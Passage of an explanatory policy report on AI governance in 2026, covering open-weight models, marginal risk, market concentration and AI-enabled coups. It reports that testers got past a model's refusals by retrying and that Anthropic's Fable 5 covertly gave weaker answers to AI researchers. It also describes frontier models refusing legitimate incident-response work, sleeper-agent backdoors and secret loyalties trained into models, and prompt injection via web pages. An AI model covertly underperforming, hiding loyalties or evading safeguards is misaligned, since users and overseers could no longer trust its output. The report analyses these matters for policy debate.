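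OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this eight days earlier, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

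perplexity = e^loss

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. For GPT-3.5, the uncertainty about each token was roughly that of a choice among 2.7 equally likely options. Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but he does not know what they would be and is not proposing that range as the limit.

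The measure is useful because a developer can track it during training, before anyone has used the finished model for harm. But OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and nobody can compare them directly with another company's results on different text.

Pachocki admits, according to Diario TI, that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers add much of this ability after a model has learned to predict text, and it can make the model more capable without changing its earlier perplexity score. A company at the limit could therefore keep building more capable agents while its score stayed the same, which is why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. If an independent evaluator held a secret set of test documents, companies' scores would be easier to compare and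 harder to game, but the evaluator would still need other tests to detect improvements made after that first stage of training.

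## Open-weight models: wider access and irreversible release

Approvals, waiting periods and agreed limits depend on the developer still controlling its model. When the Commerce Department issued its order in June 2026, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer because they used it only through an online service. Moonshot AI gave up that option in July when it published the weights of Kimi K3. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model, whatever Moonshot or a government later decides.

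### What publishing the weights changes

A hospital that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records on site. A university laboratory can study how the model works internally, and a start-up can retrain it for one task and pay only for the computing. No supplier can alter or discontinue their copies of the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says these benefits are real, and the institute needs open weights for some of its safety research.

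The developer gives up control to users, including the chance to improve its filters after somebody finds a way around them. Some licenses forbid particular uses, but a developer can hardly enforce them against users it cannot monitor.

Before release, a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals out. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks when UK AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times, without retraining the model.

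### Marginal risk

Marginal risk can be written as a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm with the next best tool

For either tool, the expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a success does.

Phishing is a low-hazard example. Suppose a gang uses a free model to write 100,000 messages, and 500 people fall for them and lose $200 each, or $100,000 in total. If the gang uses a new model that writes slightly better messages, 520 people fall for them and lose $104,000. The gang does $104,000 of harm with the new model, but the model's marginal risk is only $4,000.

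As a high-hazard example, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses existing tools to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. A model that raises that chance by half has a marginal risk of 50 expected deaths a year, even though an epidemic remains very unlikely.

Nobody can measure that "half" precisely. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the plausible effect of AI on novices' success ranged from a factor of 0.74 to 2.62. If the chance of an epidemic changed in proportion, the marginal risk would be between 26 fewer deaths a year and 162 more. The experts surveyed about that trial expected risk to rise by less than novices' success did, which would narrow the range but not show which end is right. A mistake about phishing costs money and shows up in the fraud figures, whereas a mistake about epidemics might not be discovered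 until one happens.

The next best tool also depends on the user. For a law-abiding programmer it may be Claude or ChatGPT, but someone planning an attack can get help from those services only until they block him. An open model six months behind the frontier can therefore add considerable risk, because the better models would have refused to help him.

Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument against the June order on Fable 5. According to The Next Web, it called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability that worried officials. This argument and Reflection's comparison of Beam to Kimi K3 share a weakness, which is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise the danger by 10%, together they raise it by about 160%. A regulator could guard against this by also comparing each new model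 with the tools available on a fixed date.

### How far open models are behind

The capability gap between open and closed models determines how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a comparable model. Testers usually measure it in months, by finding the closed model that an open model matches and counting back to its release.

The most thorough recent tests cover models from Z.ai, a Chinese company. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers an earlier CAISI test. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap over time in *Open-weight models*.

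| Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
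| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The results vary partly because the tests differ. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results from 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so the gap on its tests has narrowed. All these figures leave out the stronger models that leading companies keep for themselves.

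Kimi K3 briefly seemed to close the gap, but it trailed the best American models in a test of hacking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

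On the 32-step simulated attack that AISI had used to test Claude Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. But Kimi K3, which anyone could download, finished the attack in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April.

Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Epoch AI found that by October, GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. The months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones therefore help defenders only if they also get fixes to users quickly.

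### Chinese models in American companies

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the main developers are Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. American companies publish weights too, but usually not those of their best models. OpenAI and Google, for example, have released open models while selling access to stronger closed ones. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that it scored 47.7 on a widely used index, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6.

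Much of the appeal of open-weight models is their lower price. UK AISI calculated that hacking tasks both models could solve every time cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A start-up whose product calls a model thousands of times a day may not be viable at the higher price.

In April 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, began asking companies about their use of Chinese open-weight models. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Their November 20 report found that start-ups and large companies, including DoorDash, are adopting Chinese models because they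 are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairmen call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They would bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models.

Named examples cannot show what share of American companies use Chinese models. The security risk depends on how a company uses one. A company that sends requests to a server in China also sends its data there. Running downloaded weights on its own machines avoids this, but the model could still write code with subtle flaws or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against such hidden instructions than the other Chinese open models it had tested.

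A restriction in one country can push users toward models from another. If Congress made American developers wait six months before publishing weights, a company that wanted to run its own model could download one from Z.ai in the meantime, and so could a criminal. An American open model adds risk only to the extent that it is more useful to criminals than the best Chinese one, so a purely American restriction prevents harm mainly when the American model is ahead, and only until a Chinese developer catches up.

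However, American open models trail Chinese ones even without any such restriction. American developers have a commercial reason to withhold their best models, since few customers will pay for something they can download. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, instead blames limits on the data that American companies may use for training. If either explanation is right, leaving release unregulated would not by itself put American open models ahead.

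### The case for wide distribution

Zuckerberg made the fullest argument for spreading AI widely in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10. He argues that no single superintelligence can be benevolent to everyone, because people want conflicting things. Safety therefore has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and companies have capable AI and keep one another in check. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer, which would let someone win cases they deserved to lose if nobody else had one, but would make courts fairer than they are now if everyone did, because today one side can often afford better counsel.

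He applies the same reasoning to computer security. If only one person had a superintelligent hacking tool, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they would use it to find and fix flaws. On this view, the most dangerous thing a company can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

The comparison with lawyers works because both sides in a lawsuit argue the same case before a judge. Hackers and their targets are less evenly matched, because an attacker needs one flaw, while the defender has to fix them all and then persuade people to install the update. Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. He also proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so engineers can start repairing critical systems before the public gets access.

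His argument is weakest on biology. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so, and he would put more effort into controlling physical materials and speeding up cures. Both measures are sensible, but he also says that if harmful examples begin to appear, "then we should adjust our strategy." A company can do that with a model it hosts, but once it has published a model's weights, it can only make improvements in the next model.

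Meta itself does not release its models without limits. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be careful* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to choose carefully what to open-source. Along with the 2026 essay, Meta published the weights of one model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish those of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release meets them. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

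Industry had made a similar case on July 24, while officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to promote an open letter, which 25 companies and organizations had signed by then (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google and OpenAI soon signed too, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatories by August 2 and credits Microsoft with organizing the letter.

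Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues more from economics than Zuckerberg does. It says open weights let a business use a cheap model for easy work, pay frontier prices only for hard problems, and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, the signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that when everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure can affect everyone. They ask for protections against "real and demonstrated harms," a standard that works well for phishing but poorly for catastrophic risks such as epidemics.

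Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, so it profits when more organizations run their own models. That interest does not make the economic argument wrong, and Amodei accepts much of the argument. In Anthropic's position, published three days after the letter, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he objects to the assumption that broad access must help defenders more than attackers. He fears that sufficiently capable models might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense against it would take years even in the best case.

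The two sides also disagree less about distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another, than their rhetoric suggests. It is one way Chinese companies keep up, since it takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Both Amodei and the letter's signatories favor targeted legal and commercial remedies for its abuse. Zuckerberg is further from Amodei and defends a general principle that models may learn from anything their developers can observe.

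### The defenders Claude refused to help

The break-in at Hugging Face gave supporters of open weights a vivid example to cite. In the popular version of the story, Claude refused to help the victims of an AI attack, so they used a Chinese model to stop the attack.

Hugging Face's own account supports the first part. Its staff wanted AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial frontier models blocked these requests because their safeguards could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker." The company did not name the models until its second report, which identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused "a large part of that work," as quoted in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while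 OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). These Claude models apparently did not refuse all of it.

The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished an analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

The second part of the popular version is less accurate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and Fortune (2026) both credit GLM-5.2 with helping to detect the attack, and Zuckerberg writes that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions GLM-5.2 only for the analysis, after the company's monitoring system, which also uses AI, had already flagged the attack. The disclosure does not credit any model with the repairs.

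Hugging Face adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends choosing and testing a capable local model before an attack happens. Rob Lee, who co-wrote an outside review of the incident, gives the same advice in an article for the SANS Institute, a security training company. He thinks a process for requesting exceptions from an AI company is not a substitute for this preparation.

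Anthropic's program for vetted security professionals could help in the next such case, but only if the victim has already joined. The intruders at Hugging Face moved through its systems over a weekend, when few people are working to approve an application. The victim would also have to send its data to the company that hosts the model.

This is good evidence that defenders benefit from open models. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable ones, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the defenders even though it was months behind the frontier. The attackers were OpenAI's models, so an open model did not cause the incident.

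### Who owns the chips

Amodei points out that giving models away shifts some power to whoever owns the chips. This matters most for the largest models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory at half a byte each. If each chip holds 200 gigabytes, one copy needs seven chips, and probably a server with eight. At $2 an hour per chip, that server costs about $140,000 a year.

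A medium-sized company can afford this, but a household cannot. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, which a company will probably rent from one of a few giant cloud providers.

Open weights still reduce concentration, because customers can move the same model from one cloud provider to another, which they can't do when only one company is allowed to host it. Hardware also matters less for modest uses. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

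For the hardest tasks, though, Zuckerberg's argument supports Amodei's. If defenders can beat attackers by running the same models with more computing power, then access to the models does not make people equal. Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power, so some users would have far more capable help than others, and Meta would own many of the chips.

### No limits, tests, staged release or a ban

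With no limits on release, small companies avoid the cost of testing and customers get cheaper models sooner. That policy is reasonable for models whose worst likely use is writing better phishing emails. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, it leaves safety entirely to the developer's judgment, even if the developer is careless, and nobody can undo the release if that judgment is wrong.

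Amodei instead proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Because users can remove an open model's refusals, testers would have to measure what it can do without them. They could also check whether a new safety method survives an attempt to undo it. Anthropic and AE Studio, a research company, are working on one such method, called modular training.

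The exemption is difficult to define. A threshold based on training compute could exempt highly capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below both the European threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵ operations) and California's threshold (10²⁶). Yet the model scores almost as high on Epoch's index as OpenAI's GPT-5, which took about 11 times as many operations by a more speculative estimate. Defining "near the frontier" as a certain number of months behind the best model would not work either, since a model six months behind in 2027 may be more dangerous than the best model of 2026. The remaining option is the capability threshold that Anthropic has suggested.

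Foreign developers are the other difficulty. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. Some testing is possible even without an agreement. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online on July 16, the British and American institutes released their joint assessment on July 23, and Moonshot published the weights on July 27. The institutes had no power to stop the release, but they could warn defenders what to expect.

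A developer could deliberately lengthen such an interval through a staged release, in which it first hosts the model so that defenders can use it to find and fix flaws, and publishes the weights later. Customers would still eventually get the independence they want. The delay helps most with software flaws, which people can repair in weeks or months, and least with biology, where a vaccine may take years. It also puts the developer at a disadvantage if a competitor publishes a similar model first. The marginal risk of the developer's own release would then be lower, but only because the competitor's release had already introduced the danger.

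A ban on publishing weights would do the most to prevent irreversible mistakes, but it would have to apply in every country with a capable developer. The much narrower ban that officials reportedly considered in July would have stopped American companies from using Chinese models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made clear to reporters that he did not support it, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei also opposes it, because the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also says such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Customers who now pay 28 cents for a task would be among those paying more as a result.

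The House chairmen's proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure is easier to defend. It is meant to protect the organizations that use the models from faulty or tampered-with versions, and American law can reach those organizations. It would not stop a criminal from downloading the same weights at home.

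## What concentrated control over AI costs the public

Licensing, approval powers and limits on open release all leave fewer people in control of the most capable AI, which is supposed to make everyone else safer. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) made an early and detailed case against this trade-off. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and perhaps a license to develop them. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

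### The argument against the trade

Howard argues that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse a general-purpose model, because people can use it for almost anything, as they can a computer or a pen. If a regulator demands that guarantee, the developer has to keep the model to itself and give the public only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study how it works and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead grows. Anyone else who wants that power has a reason to steal the weights, pay to train a model, or get a job with access to the full model. Howard expects the rich and the unscrupulous to succeed most often.

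Howard argues that if AI stops improving much, licensing is unnecessary but does limited damage. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing gives control of it to a few companies, supervised by a board that might itself become the most powerful group in the world. Licensing therefore becomes more dangerous as AI gets more powerful, but so does going without it, because a model that could make a company stronger than a state could also greatly help a lone attacker. Like Zuckerberg, Howard answers that most people would use open models to defend themselves, and his argument has the same weakness on epidemics.

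Howard would regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it, on the grounds that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face break-in makes this position harder to defend, because a rule on how customers use AI would not have covered OpenAI's own tests.

Konwinski makes a similar case with three more years of evidence. He worries about a "permissioned frontier," where scientists can work on the best systems only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He contrasts this with the internet, which telecom and computing companies had strong reasons to close. It stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could build on without permission. He thinks AI is becoming closed because of the incentives of a few organizations, not because anyone planned it.

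The shared argument has three premises:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI gains power over people who can use it only on the controller's terms.
2. Good intentions do not reliably limit that power.
3. Concentrated control is hard to undo.

Events in 2026 support the claims about power and good intentions. The evidence on reversibility is mixed, because companies' market shares have changed quickly while ownership of computing power has become more concentrated. Even if all three claims are true, they count against a safety rule only if the rule makes control more concentrated than it would otherwise be.

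### Market power

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds the squares of every company's percentage share of a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four equal companies produce an index of 2,500, and a monopoly produces 10,000. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the concentration index for each step in making AI, from refined minerals to finished models. He found the least concentration in models, which get the most public debate, and the most in the physical inputs. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, studied prices and market shares for models alone. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* covers revenue, and Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips.

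| What is measured | Largest shares | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Top company 19% | 1,149 | Akimitsu |
| Market for model services, early 2026 | OpenAI 34%, top four 81% | 2,086 | Du |
| Revenue of AI start-ups, May 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI 89% | — | The Information |
| Cloud services, 2025 | Top three 63% | 1,410 | Akimitsu |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Top five 71% | — | Epoch AI |
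| AI accelerator chips, 2025 | Top company 86% | — | Akimitsu |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | TSMC 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |

The figures for models differ so much partly because OpenRouter is an unusual market. It lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one service, so its customers are probably more willing to switch than most. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of the activity there. Revenue is much more concentrated. If two companies split 89% of start-up revenue evenly, the HHI would be at least 3,960, though that revenue excludes Google and Meta and so isn't a complete market. A survey by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) found that OpenAI received about 56% of large businesses' spending on models, but the firm invests in AI companies, so its survey deserves some caution.

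With an index of 2,086, the market is highly concentrated under the current threshold, though Du uses an older one and calls it "moderately concentrated." It was much more concentrated in early 2023, when the index was 4,558. Over the next three years, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months, so a lead in selling models has so far been fairly easy to lose.

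Falling prices also suggest real competition, at least for older abilities. Companies charge for models by the token, and the price of a million input tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, in February 2025. Du estimates that prices for the cheapest models halve about every 1.1 years, but he found no steady decline for the most expensive ones. Early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, cost many times more than others until DeepSeek offered one at $0.55 per million tokens, 96% less than OpenAI's. Du concludes that the high price reflected market power rather than cost. That is plausible, but DeepSeek may also have had a cheaper design or accepted thin profits to win customers.

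Computing power, by contrast, has become more concentrated. The five largest owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 63% of it in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, some of which also compete with them. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and sells a competing model. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that European competition authorities have identified access to computing, cloud services, data and distribution as points where a company could shut out rivals or lock in customers. A cloud company that competes with its customer can raise prices or offer the newest chips to its own researchers first. It may also prefer the rental income. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, agreed to rent an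 entire data center to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

Antitrust law can do little about the most concentrated steps in chipmaking. TSMC, which does most advanced packaging, is in Taiwan, and ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is in the Netherlands. Akimitsu therefore expects governments to fight over these steps with export controls and subsidies.

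This concentration also harms people who are not customers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies report about their best systems. The public then has fewer independent experts to consult when a company says that a model is safe or that a competitor's model is dangerous.

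### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people who seemed to be developing frontier AI, without telling them.

Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, which Anthropic has since removed. The safeguard targeted work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. When it detected such a request, it could rewrite the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of retraining to make the answer worse. But for risky requests about biology or hacking, users would see that a less capable model was answering instead.

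Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could still be large. If they accounted for 0.1% of all traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. If they were heavy users and accounted for 1% of traffic, 3% of their requests would.

Secrecy made the restriction more harmful than an open refusal would have been. An engineer who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who gets a subtly bad answer may spend a week on it or conclude that a good idea doesn't work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also worried about academic researchers, who could no longer trust their own measurements of the model.

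Anthropic said in the system card that it imposed the limits because it worried about speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks, perhaps without similar safeguards. It chose hidden limits because users can probe visible ones for weaknesses. Hidden limits could also be narrower, which would let the company release the model sooner and block fewer innocent requests.

But the policy also protected Anthropic's business. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and a later section of the same document calls the measures "competitive use safeguards." Anthropic's own staff kept using the model in their research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Howard's objection that the leading company was allowing itself to do frontier research with its best model while sabotaging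 others who tried. The safety reason would have been more convincing if the limit had also applied to Anthropic, as the waiting period Amodei proposed in November would.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who are not hostile to AI safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's could get worse help with the AI part of their work.

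Late on June 10, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and the user would see the change every time. The company warned that this could mean more false alarms. It kept the restriction, which Willison thought it should have dropped.

This is good evidence that control of a model gives a company power over its customers' work. It also supports Konwinski's remark that "good intentions are not a governance system." Anthropic probably did fear a reckless competitor, and that fear led it to deceive paying customers. The policy lasted less than two days because the company had described it in a public document, outsiders read it, and the critics included people whose opinion Anthropic valued. If the document had omitted the policy, the affected users might never have found out.

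The quick reversal also shows that a private decision can be easy to undo when customers know about it and can go elsewhere. Konwinski's deeper complaint is that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. Most companies can choose their customers, and few people think a carmaker has to sell engines to its competitors. His complaint is stronger if AI becomes something nearly every other business needs, like electricity or a telephone network.

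### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to acquire political power, which it can then use to protect its market. Companies already do this through lobbying and campaign money. Advanced AI might have a more drastic effect by removing a ruler's need for other people.

People who try to seize a government have always needed many others to go along. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but their attempt collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes how AI could weaken that protection:

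- A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
- Leaders of an AI company train a secret loyalty into a model. The model passes its tests, goes to work in an army or a ministry, and later acts on their behalf.
- A few insiders have sole use of a model far better than any other at hacking, designing weapons, persuasion and planning, and use it to gain power before anyone outside understands what it can do.

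No one has carried out such a coup, and armies still consist overwhelmingly of people. Hidden loyalties are less hypothetical. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and this behavior survived standard safety training. A loyalty to a particular person would be harder to build and to conceal over years of use, but a test that doesn't include the trigger might miss it. The leading companies already have exclusive access to models stronger than the ones they sell, but outsiders cannot judge whether any of those models gives its owner a decisive advantage.

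Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that fall on both sides of the dispute over regulation. They want several independent suppliers for critical government systems and wider access to frontier capabilities, which would disperse power. They also want outside audits for secret loyalties and stronger oversight of AI companies, which would require rules.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose political power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Companies need employees and customers. Pay for labor has been about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

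If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human employees lose out to those that don't. Wages shrink, so people have less to spend, and businesses respond less to what they want. The state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies. If a government got 80% of its revenue from taxes on ordinary workers, a general strike would soon leave it short of money. If AI companies paid that 80% instead, the same strike would hardly affect its budget, but the companies could pressure the government by threatening to move abroad.

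People could still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to become a weaker check as companies use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. They describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but decide little, and a worse one, in which AI outbids people for land and energy and people struggle to meet basic needs. Oil states are a partial precedent, since their rulers can rely on oil money and need little from taxpayers. But Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong.

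*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one, and notes that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption could easily fail. Voters who lose their jobs can elect governments that tax or restrict AI, and companies may stop buying automation if few people can afford their products. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that each of these defenses weakens as the others do. Economists can at least check one prediction of their theory, that labor's share of the economy would have to fall a long way before the rest of the scenario could happen.

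Gradual disempowerment complicates the case for dispersing AI as widely as possible. Competition drives the process, so 500 AI companies could replace workers as thoroughly as five could, and perhaps faster. Dispersing control of AI makes a coup harder, but it does little to preserve the bargaining power people get from being needed.

### How much concentration comes from rules

The leading companies became dominant while facing almost no regulation. Most of the rise in the five cloud owners' share of computing power came before any frontier AI law took effect. Amodei, who gained more from this than almost anyone, said in February 2026 that he was "somewhat uncomfortable" with power that had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

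Growth alone could take the process much further. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, their share after *t* years is

share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

This reaches about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI calls its version of the calculation naive because the two companies might run out of chips or money first, but no part of the calculation depends on regulation.

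How much a rule adds to the cost of building a model depends on the kind of rule and whom it covers. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. For a newcomer that spends $2 billion in a year to build one, the $10 million compliance program assumed earlier adds 0.5%. A three-month wait for approval, with spending at the same rate, adds as much as $500 million, or 25%. A refused license makes the whole investment worthless. Howard's fear of licensing is therefore much better supported than a general claim that safety rules create monopolies.

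The entrants that have done the most to lower prices had much smaller budgets. Du lists a training cost of $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3, compared with $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The smaller figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, but a $10 million compliance program would have nearly tripled it. Current thresholds mostly prevent such added costs. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, too few to trigger the American laws or Europe's heavier duties. The licenses Howard opposed would have applied to any model as good as the best available, however cheap it was to train. Other thresholds based on capability could also cover low-budget competitors.

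### When companies decide alone

Without public rules, AI companies currently make most of the decisions about who may use the best models, what those models refuse to do and how fast the next ones arrive. Anthropic's hidden limits, for example, were not a response to any law, and no regulator had a part in ending them.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, takes this objection further than most critics of concentration. Amodei had written that AI should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes." Lovely replies that such a process would begin with the question of whether to build machines that replace human labor at all, and that "no one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Companies invite the public only to adjust the details. For example, Anthropic once helped gather about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for Claude, but it alone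 decided whether and how to use them.

Lovely also argues that if Amodei's estimates are right, the oversight he wants will arrive after the most important decisions have been made. In September 2026, Amodei told CBS that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company. He said he would prefer joint oversight by several democracies, which he thought would take years to arrange. But he has also written that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027.

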